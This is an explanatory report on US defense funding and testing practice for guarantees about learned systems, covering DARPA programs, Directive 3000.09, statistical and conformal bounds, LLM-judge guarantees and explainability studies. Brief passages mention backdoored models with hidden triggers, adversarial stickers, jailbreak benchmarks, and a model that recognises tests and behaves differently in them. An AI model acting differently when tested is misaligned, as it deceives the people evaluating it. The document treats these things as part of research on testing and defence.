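# DARPA's AI Quantified and US defense funding for guarantees about learned systems

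## Why the Pentagon wants guarantees, and what a guarantee contains

Since 2016, US defense research agencies have funded a series of programs meant to make learned systems predictable enough to rely on. A learned system gets its behavior from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include image classifiers, large language models and the steering networks of some drones. The best-known funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which opened the Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program in 2024. According to DARPA's *AIQ* page, researchers will test the hypothesis that mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, when the ability will or will not appear, and why. Earlier programs had narrower targets, such as explaining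 a model's decisions or proving that small changes to an image cannot fool the model.

### Predicting performance before use

Armed forces can rarely release a learned system, watch where it errs and retrain it the next week, as a company can with a film recommender. A targeting system may first be used against a real enemy on the first day of a war, the enemy will have hidden some of its equipment and tactics until then, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Commanders also need to know how often a system fails so that they can plan around it. If an officer knows that a sensor misses one truck in ten, for example, they can add a second sensor of another type.

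In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Matt Turek of DARPA's Information Innovation Office described the goal as AI "that we can bet our lives on" without being foolish. He guessed that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs already involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. The forces that would use the results are also reorganizing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the planning for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare.

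The US Air Force encountered this problem on a small scale with an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 in remarks reported by the news site Defense One. The program had worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When engineers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. Its confidence scores implied that it would be right about 90 percent of the time. For a commander, the misplaced confidence is worse than the low accuracy, because nothing in the output warned of the errors. These figures come from a general's talk rather than a published test, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

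Researchers would describe the episode with two terms. Generalization is performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use ("distribution" here means how often each kind of input turns up). A detector that has only memorized its training photographs generalizes badly even when nothing has shifted. But a detector can also handle new photographs from the old sensor very well and still fail badly on a new sensor, which seems to be what happened in the Air Force program.

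DARPA sees a similar problem with language models. It says current evaluation amounts to giving AI systems the kind of quizzes people take, and that there is no reason to expect the same answers after a simple rewording, let alone in real use. That slightly overstates the problem, because an evaluator can reword the questions and test again, and passing many rewordings is some reason to trust the model. But retesting covers only the rewordings somebody thought of, and DARPA's conclusion that guarantees about generalization need mathematics is about the cases nobody tested.

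### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 under the title *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the same primer.) The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can select and attack targets without further operator input. The first version neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, though people often suppose the policy does one or the other. The 2023 version requires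 only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive is more demanding about testing. Developers must put autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through verification and validation (checks that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose) and realistic trials. The trials must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." If a weapon contains AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After the first operational tests, the service that owns the weapon must test later software changes and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. This is in effect a rule about distribution shift, though the directive never uses the term.

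The directive gives no number. It asks developers to "minimize" failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 revision replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence" and called the new wording softer. It is softer, but it is also closer to what any finite test can provide, and the directive's section on testing still uses "ensure".

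Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category such as a supervised system that defends a ship or base against incoming attack. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to tell from outside how much effect the review has in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet had to go through it.

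The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees trials under combat-like conditions, reports that these trials routinely expose new vulnerabilities and failure modes. It also says that software and AI models are too complex to evaluate with dedicated operational tests alone. Newer guidance from the Department of Defense describes test methods. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is about testing during development, covers adversarial testing, monitoring a system while it runs, "quantified risks" and task-by-task certification.

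It is unclear whether the 2023 directive still stands in late 2026. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* about what its definitions should cover. The 2023 wording therefore reliably describes the rules only up to that summer. The basic testing requirement probably still applies, because the same memorandum requires agencies to test and validate AI systems and to make them reliable and robust. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw far more continuity than change.

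Others worry about speed. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that compressed testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would have the operational test office check these weapons, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year, and better mathematics will not help much without people to run the trials.

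### The four parts of a guarantee

Lawyers can work with words like "sufficient", "acceptable" and "realistic", but engineers need something they can check. A technical guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds for a stated set of inputs, with stated confidence, under stated assumptions.

Suppose a vehicle detector draws boxes around vehicles in drone pictures. Its makers claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it finds at least 90 percent of the vehicles in daylight pictures of desert roads, provided the test pictures are a random sample of those it will process in use.

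- The property is the behavior that the makers promise, here a miss rate of at most 10 percent. False alarms do not enter into it. A detector that drew a box around every rock and bush could satisfy this guarantee and be useless.
- The set of inputs is daylight pictures of desert roads. Snow and dusk lie outside it, and the guarantee gives no information about either. The detector might do well in snow. Nobody has promised that it will.
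- The confidence is the 95 percent, and it measures something different from the 90. Testers see only a sample, and a lucky sample can flatter a bad detector. A confidence of 95 percent means that the testers' procedure would let a false claim through at most one time in twenty. (It is also different from the score that a detector attaches to each box, which is what misled people in the Air Force case.)
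- The assumptions are whatever has to be true for the rest to follow. The sample must be random and the labels on the test pictures correct, the software must not have changed since the test, and nobody may have altered the scene to deceive the camera.

The assumptions cause the most trouble in practice, because testers often cannot tell from the test data that one of them is false. For example, a thousand pictures from Nevada don't show how a road in another desert differs.

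This example is a statistical guarantee: a claim about average or probable behavior on inputs drawn from some distribution. If $D$ stands for the distribution of vehicles in such pictures, and $f$ for the detector, the makers claim that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f \text{ misses } x] \le 0.10,$$

and they accept a 5 percent chance that an unrepresentative test sample has led them to claim this wrongly. How many test pictures that takes is a matter of bounds from test data, which have a theory of their own.

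A worst-case guarantee is a claim about every input in a set, including inputs that an adversary picks. For a set $S$ it has the form "for all $x$ in $S$, the property holds", with no averaging. For example, $S$ might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a truck by at most two brightness levels, out of 255, at any pixel. If a computer can prove that the detector reports a truck for every picture in $S$, then no attacker who stays within that limit can hide the truck. Such a proof needs no test sample, so its confidence can be 100 percent. But $S$ covers only small changes to a single photograph, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker throws a tarpaulin over the truck.

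Armed forces have a particular reason to care about the difference, because an opponent can choose the conditions a system faces and will choose bad ones. A detector might miss every vehicle under camouflage netting and find all the others. If 2 percent of the vehicles in a test collection are under netting, it scores 98 percent. If the enemy then learns of the weakness and nets half of its vehicles, the same detector finds only 50 percent. The original score was correct, but only for the test distribution. In his interview with CSIS, Turek gave a sharper example, a specially designed sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus, though he offered it as an illustration, not as something that had happened in the field.

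The four parts also help in reading official language. The White House's 2026 memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions." This definition includes a property and leaves room for a set of inputs. Robustness is a much broader requirement, defined as keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." Testers can sample the intended conditions, but the conditions outside them have no limit, so any guarantee of robustness must either set one (this much noise, these kinds of weather) or rest on an assumption about how much conditions can change. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap. Its property is that the weapon works as anticipated with few unintended engagements, and its inputs are realistic environments with an adaptive enemy. The confidence it requires is "sufficient",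 and its assumptions are mostly unstated.

### How the money moves

The United States founded DARPA in 1958, in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, to prevent strategic surprise and, according to Turek, to create it. Its program managers come up with the ideas. The agency hires them from universities, companies and other parts of government for a few years at a time. A manager who sees a gap in what the military can do, or in what anyone understands, designs a program to close it, usually over three to five years. The manager then publishes a solicitation that divides the work into separately funded technical areas, for example one for theory and another for software. Teams from universities, companies and laboratories bid for the work, and DARPA calls the winners "performers".

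The solicitation normally lists metrics, which are often numeric and often get stricter with each phase. The practice goes back at least to George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, whose questions for anyone proposing a program included what the midterm and final exams would be. DARPA usually pays a team separate from the performers, often from a government laboratory or a nonprofit research center, to build the tests, hold back data and score the results. A performer that falls short can lose its funding at the end of a phase. DARPA names the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, as a partner for AIQ.

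This arrangement suits some guarantees better than others. Within a few months, an evaluation team can measure a detector's miss rate or count the attacks that get past a defense. A claim about untested conditions is much harder to check, because the evaluators must invent conditions that the performers did not foresee, and a pass still covers only those conditions.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), under the Director of National Intelligence, is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. It copies most of DARPA's practices, including temporary program managers and independent testing. Its main program in this field, TrojAI, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when a trigger is present.

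The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research fund basic science for their services, mostly through grants to university researchers, including the large multi-university awards known as MURIs. A professor with such a grant is expected to make progress on a question, and typically produces a theorem or a paper. The grants seldom come with a numeric target or an outside team to check the work. DARPA also pays for basic research, but it starts from a perceived gap and sets particular problems. Turek was firm that it does not simply hand out seed money, as the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, might.

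The table lists the six programs by the year of their solicitation; work usually began some months later.

| Program | Agency | Solicitation | Kind of guarantee sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA | 2016 | No formal guarantee; explanations that help a user predict when a model will err |
| Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) | DARPA | 2017 | Mostly measured performance: a system keeps old skills while it learns new ones |
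| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017 | Worst-case proofs at design time, with monitors that check the assumptions during operation |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | 2019 | Resistance to deliberate attack, worst-case where possible, within a stated limit on the attacker |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019 | Statistical: detection of backdoored models at a measured error rate |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | DARPA | 2024 | Mathematical prediction of when a capability will appear, including on inputs outside the tests |

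## What testing can establish, and where it stops

The usual evidence for a guarantee is a test record. Suppose a vehicle detector completes 3,000 trials without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass such a test about three times in four. But a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would almost never pass. If the trials meet certain conditions, statisticians can calculate which failure rates a clean record rules out.

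### What a clean record proves

If a system fails at rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives almost exactly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, all $n$ trials would succeed less than one time in twenty, so testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it is no higher. Under this rule, known as the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1 percent. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent.

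Most systems fail more often than that, and some failures are partial, such as missing two vehicles out of five in a picture. Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, covers any loss between 0 and 1. If $\hat R$ is the average loss in $n$ independent trials and $R$ is the true average, then with probability at least $1-\beta$

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

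With 3,000 trials and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 2.2 percentage points. This is much looser than the rule of three because the margin is the same whatever the observed loss, so it must be wide enough for failure rates near 50 percent, where results vary by chance far more than they do near zero.

If the desert-road detector finds every vehicle in a test, 29 vehicles are enough to support the claim that it finds at least 90 percent of vehicles. If it misses 5 percent of them, Hoeffding's bound requires 600 vehicles, although an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires fewer than 200. Ordinary performance claims can therefore be checked with relatively few trials, but showing that a failure rate is at most one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

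Independence is a stricter condition than it looks. Three thousand video frames from one flight show the same few trucks in the same light, and may be worth little more than a handful of trials. Engineers must also finish the system before they see the test data. If they fix each failure and rerun the same test until nothing fails, the clean record proves very little. (Strictly, the count also starts again after every software update.)

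The 0.1 percent is also an average over whatever mix of conditions the testers used. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place at night, a commander planning a night attack can conclude from the clean record only that the failure rate at night is below about 10 percent.

### When conditions in use differ from the test

Everything so far assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs in the test. If they don't, a second bound applies. For a loss between 0 and 1,

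$$R_{\text{use}} \le R_{\text{test}} + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $P$ is the distribution in testing and $Q$ the distribution in use. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. The reasoning behind the bound is short. A shift raises the average loss only by moving probability from inputs where the loss is low to inputs where it is high. The distance measures how much probability moves, and the loss on that part can rise by at most 1.

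A distance of 0.05 between test and deployment conditions raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 percent, after 3,000 clean trials, to 5.1 percent. Another 30,000 trials under the test conditions would hardly lower it, because the shift accounts for 5 of the 5.1 percentage points.

The bound can be exact. If the detector misses exactly the vehicles under camouflage netting, and their share rises from 2 percent in the test to 50 percent in use with nothing else changing, the distance is 0.48. The bound is then 2 percent plus 48 percent, or 50 percent, and the detector does miss half the vehicles. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A new camera that adds faint, harmless noise to every picture can push the distance close to 1, because the test contained no noisy pictures. The bound would then be about 100 percent, even though the detector works as well as before.

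In practice, testers usually don't know the distance. Before a war they have no sample of wartime inputs. Even with one, a comparison of two samples can show that the distributions differ by at least some amount, but it cannot easily show that they differ by at most some amount, which is what the bound needs. A drift alarm that stays silent is weak evidence for the same reason. The two distributions can differ in some feature that the alarm does not measure. (If a model can recognize a test and behave differently in it, the test itself is such a feature.)

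### Conformal prediction

The bounds above concern a system's overall failure rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, instead provides a guarantee about the system's outputs. The system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and the set is larger when the prediction is more uncertain. The common "split" version works as follows for a classifier and a target of 90 percent.

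1. Set aside some labelled examples that played no part in training, say 999 pictures. This is the calibration set.
2. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a picture. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the 999 pictures and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 900th score as the threshold. In general, for $n$ pictures and an error rate $\alpha$, it is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
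5. For a new picture, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every label to which the classifier gives at least 20 percent. For a picture that the classifier rates 55 percent truck, 30 percent bus and 10 percent tank, the set is {truck, bus}.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new picture is of the same kind as the calibration pictures, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of falling in the first 900, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad one returns sets too large to be useful.

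"Of the same kind" here means that the calibration pictures and the new one are exchangeable, so every ordering of them is equally probable. This is true of independent draws from one distribution, but not of pictures from a front line where the enemy changes its camouflage every month, because the later pictures differ systematically from the earlier ones.

The 90 percent is also an average over all inputs. If rocket launchers make up one vehicle in twenty, a method with 90 percent coverage overall might cover nearly 93 percent of the other vehicles and only 40 percent of the launchers. Testers can calibrate separately for launchers only if they have enough pictures of them.

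In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to preserve the guarantee when the inputs shift in a known way, by weighting the calibration examples. Suppose dusk pictures make up 10 percent of the calibration set but 40 percent of the pictures in use. Each dusk picture then gets a weight of 4 and each daylight picture a weight of two-thirds. The threshold becomes the score at which the running total of weights, starting from the lowest score, reaches 90 percent of the total weight. That total includes the new picture's own weight, as if its score were infinitely high. The 90 percent guarantee then holds for the new mix.

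This assumes that the relation between pictures and correct labels stays the same, and that every kind of input in use had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. For example, if the set could not have included pictures with snow, no weighting can correct for their absence. The weights must also be right, and for a battlefield somebody has to estimate them.

### A bound for language models that judge other models

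Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another, for example by labeling its answers safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes upper limits on how often such judges are wrong. The paper lists no defense agency among its funders, but its result is a good indication of what statistical guarantees can now do for large models.

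Hoeffding's bound needs test data that played no part in training, and labelled safety data are scarce. PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") let researchers train on all their data and compute a guarantee from the same data. In exchange, the bound includes a penalty for complexity. Before looking at the data, the researchers fix a code that assigns a string of bits to every model they might end up with. There are few short strings, so if a model with a short string fits the data well, luck is an unlikely explanation. If the string takes $K$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\beta$

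$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{2n}}.$$

This is a slightly weaker form of the bound in the paper, but it shows the resemblance to Hoeffding's. The main addition is the term in $K$, and the bound is useful only when $K$ is small compared with the number of examples.

Lamb and colleagues found a way to meet that condition even with a model of billions of parameters. They started from existing judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and counted only the bits of the adjustment they trained on top. The existing judge's own bits don't have to be counted because it is fixed before the data arrive. With heavy compression, the adjustment to an 8-billion-parameter model took as little as 80 bits. The table gives the range across five judges, at 95 percent confidence.

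| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Guaranteed maximum error | Error on separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |

On the largest benchmark, the guarantee is within about two points of the measured error, which is impressive for models of this size. Judges with an ordinary, much longer adjustment made fewer errors on BeaverTails, about 14 percent, but the bound on their error rate was 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. A tester with plenty of data may not need PAC-Bayes. On the two smallest benchmarks, simple bounds from held-out data became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds once the researchers set aside about a tenth of the examples.

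A judge that is wrong one time in six is also too unreliable to be the only safeguard on anything dangerous. The guarantee holds only for a fixed model being judged, with one system prompt and one distribution of user prompts, and the paper excludes distribution shift from its scope. The Egida benchmark consists of attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers, so the guarantee can cover attacks, but only those from the same distribution as the sample.

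### How the Pentagon tests learned systems

Much of the Pentagon's recent work on testing is about the assumptions behind these bounds. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) pays for a shared set of software tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), because separate programs had been building their own tools, which often did not work together. The software company Kitware writes two of the JATIC tools and describes the effort in *CDAO JATIC*. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit alters test images to imitate a particular sensor, so testers can see how far a detector's performance falls. Its other tool, which grew out of DARPA's Explainable AI program, marks the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision.

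A third tool, DataEval, checks the test data. It finds duplicates and corrupt images, measures how well a test set covers the conditions of interest, and compares new data with the training data to detect drift. These checks can show that an assumption is violated, but they do not provide the distance missing from the shift bound.

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for operational testing, from its operational test office (DOT&E), requires testers to keep an independent test set that developers never see. The set must represent real operations and also include examples unlike the training data. Test plans must use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, and testers must make it possible to detect drift in the field quickly. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test set matches the operational environment, but it sets no required value.

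However, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), because the department considers test methods for them immature. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), a DOT&E-sponsored study, found it fairly straightforward to build a test system for ordinary classifiers. It similarly concluded, though, that generative models need more research on metrics, data, and how to weigh results across tasks with competing goals.

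DOT&E has since lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists authorized civilian posts that total 89 before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Scanlon reported that by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field.

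The Pentagon expected the cuts to save $300 million, and GAO agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

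Outsiders can also see less of the Pentagon's weapons testing. The department stopped publishing its testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). It also removed earlier reports, calling this a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the department's website on August 17, but without links to them. POGO also pointed out that the law requires an unclassified annual report to Congress.

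Policy in 2026 favored speed. A January strategy from the Department of War (2026) refocused CDAO on seven projects, including one that tries out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Hegseth wrote in his memo to commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the memo lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute. It can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons before full production, but it seems able to waive the testing manual's requirements, which are department policy.

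Under the same memo, a main criterion in future purchases is whether the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Many of these will be generative models, which the 2024 manual leaves out. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises to overhaul test policy and make wider use of data from contractors and early fielding. However, contractors' data are less likely to meet the condition that developers never saw the test.

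The offices that check compliance are also understaffed. The Pentagon office for responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

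### More field trials, and the conditions they miss

There is a good case for much more field testing than most systems get. More trials lower the first term of the shift bound, and realistic trials lower the second because their inputs are closer to those of combat. Laboratory scores are a poor substitute for field trials, and CNAS (2025), a think tank, warned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. It also noted that a failed test puts fewer lives at risk when the system is uncrewed, and recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to make trials more efficient.

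In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) criticized the Pentagon's 1-to-9 scale for rating a technology's maturity. A system can reach level 7 after a prototype is demonstrated in an operational environment, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They argued that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases where a physical system needs a few, and that the extra testing is worthwhile because failure in combat would be worse.

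But the same arithmetic limits what field trials can show about rare conditions. If a condition arises on one mission in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 missions for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. To show that the system fails in that condition less than 1 percent of the time, they need about 300 encounters with it without a failure, which would take about three million missions.

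Testers who know what the condition is can avoid most of this cost by staging it 300 times, on a range or in a simulator. DOT&E's annual report accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible" and calls for simulation to fill the gap, with physical tests to check the simulators. A million simulated runs without a failure cost little and bound the failure rate in the simulator at three in a million. A bound for the battlefield must also allow for the difference between the simulator and real combat, and physical tests cannot measure that difference for a condition nobody has observed.

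Conditions that nobody has thought of are the hardest case, and Browne and Bailey concede that some unknowns will always remain. More field testing will reveal some of them by accident, which is a good reason to do it. It helps much less against an adversary who can watch the trials, or guess what they covered, and then choose something else. Testers cannot stage a new decoy that the enemy has kept secret, and passing any number of trials without that decoy establishes no limit on how often the system will fall for it.

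## The Explainable AI program and explanation as a way to predict a model

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, took a different approach to untested conditions. Users who understand why a model gives its answers may be able to predict when it will fail, even in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

Suppose the desert-road detector has learned to find trucks by the dust they raise. Every truck in the test pictures raised dust, so the detector scores almost perfectly, and testing it on more pictures from the same roads would only confirm the score. But a user who learns that it relies on dust can predict that it will miss parked trucks and trucks on wet roads, even without pictures of either. This works only if the explanation describes what the model computes and the user draws the right conclusion from it.

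### Twelve teams and a model of explanation

The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was aimed at people who depend on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts and the operators who test autonomous vehicles. An explanation was supposed to tell them how the system would behave in future as well as why it had made one decision. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, listed what a user should eventually be able to say, including "I know when you'll fail". (David Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019.)

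Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built models and interfaces to explain them. Eight teams worked on data analytics, where an analyst must decide which of the items an algorithm flags in video, text and other data to pursue. Six worked on autonomy, where an operator must decide which missions to give a machine that learned by trial and error in simulation. Three teams worked on both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

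A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In the team's account, an explanation changes the user's mental model, their picture of how the system works. A better mental model should improve the user's performance and help them judge when to trust the system. The team recommended measuring each step separately, using measures such as the user's satisfaction with an explanation and their ability to predict the system's decisions in new situations.

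DARPA also wanted a computational model that could forecast how well an explanation would work. In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers and lead evaluator called this goal "a bridge too far". They had also dropped the plan to test every team on common problems, because they thought exploring many tasks was more useful. Instead, the evaluator scored the design of each team's user studies. This probably improved the studies, but it left the program without a common measure of how much any method helped.

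### How to explain one picture

Many of the teams used saliency maps, which color the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. RISE, a method Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues at Boston University published in 2018, makes such a map by hiding parts of an image.

1. Choose a picture $x$ and the output to explain, for example the classifier's probability $f(x)$ that it shows a truck.
2. Generate several thousand random masks. Each is a coarse grid in which about half the cells are transparent and half are black, enlarged and blurred to the size of the picture.
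3. Lay each mask $m_i$ over the picture, run the classifier on the result and record the truck probability.
4. Give each pixel $u$ the average truck probability over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(u) = \frac{\sum_i m_i(u)\, f(x \odot m_i)}{\sum_i m_i(u)},$$

where $m_i(u)$ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $x \odot m_i$ is the masked picture.

5. Color the pixels with high values red and those with low values blue.

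If the truck probability averages 0.8 when the dust is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, the dust turns red. A patch of sky that makes no difference gets about 0.55 and stays in the middle of the scale. Gradient methods are faster but require access to the network's weights. They use calculus to find how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, which takes one pass through the network.

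A team at Rutgers University used a method called Bayesian teaching to explain a classifier's decisions with examples (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*). They started from a picture the classifier had labelled and looked for four training pictures, two from each of two categories, that would teach a person to expect that label. A second model stood in for the person, and the team preferred sets of examples that made this model likely to give the same label as the classifier, whether or not the label was correct. Applying the same mathematics to pixels instead of whole pictures gives RISE, so they could add saliency maps too.

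### What users could predict

Yang and colleagues then showed people pictures and asked which of two labels the classifier had given each one. One group of 66 also saw examples and saliency maps, while a control group of 76 saw only the pictures. The classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the pictures. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Pictures | Without explanations | With explanations |
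|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People in the control group mostly assumed that the classifier would see what they saw. Explanations weakened that assumption, which improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong but worsened them when it was right. The overall gain therefore depends on the unusually high share of mistakes. If the same rates held for a classifier that was wrong 10 percent of the time, explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80 to 75 percent. Out of 1,000 pictures, users would anticipate 11 more of the 100 errors but wrongly doubt 57 more of the 900 correct answers. Anticipating more errors might justify the extra doubt when the classifier is part of a weapon, but might not for an analyst with a long queue.

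The figures also suggest that the explanations mostly made people more suspicious, and only slightly better at telling errors from correct answers. In signal detection theory, $d'$ measures this ability separately from suspicion, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell errors from correct answers. Calculated roughly from the group averages, $d'$ rises only from 0.60 to 0.65 with the explanations.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), from SRI International and the University of California, San Diego, found a similar pattern. Its 90 participants predicted whether a system would correctly answer questions about pictures. Fifteen saw no explanations, and five other groups of 15 saw various kinds, including heat maps and short texts. Explanations clearly improved predictions when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001),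 but not when it was right (p = 0.061). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the more than 10,000 predictions came from only 90 people, and one person's predictions are not independent of each other.

In both experiments, the system had to process the picture before anyone could explain its answer, so the participants were working out a decision it had already made, using clues from that decision. An officer planning a mission needs to know what the system will do with inputs it has not yet received, which is harder.

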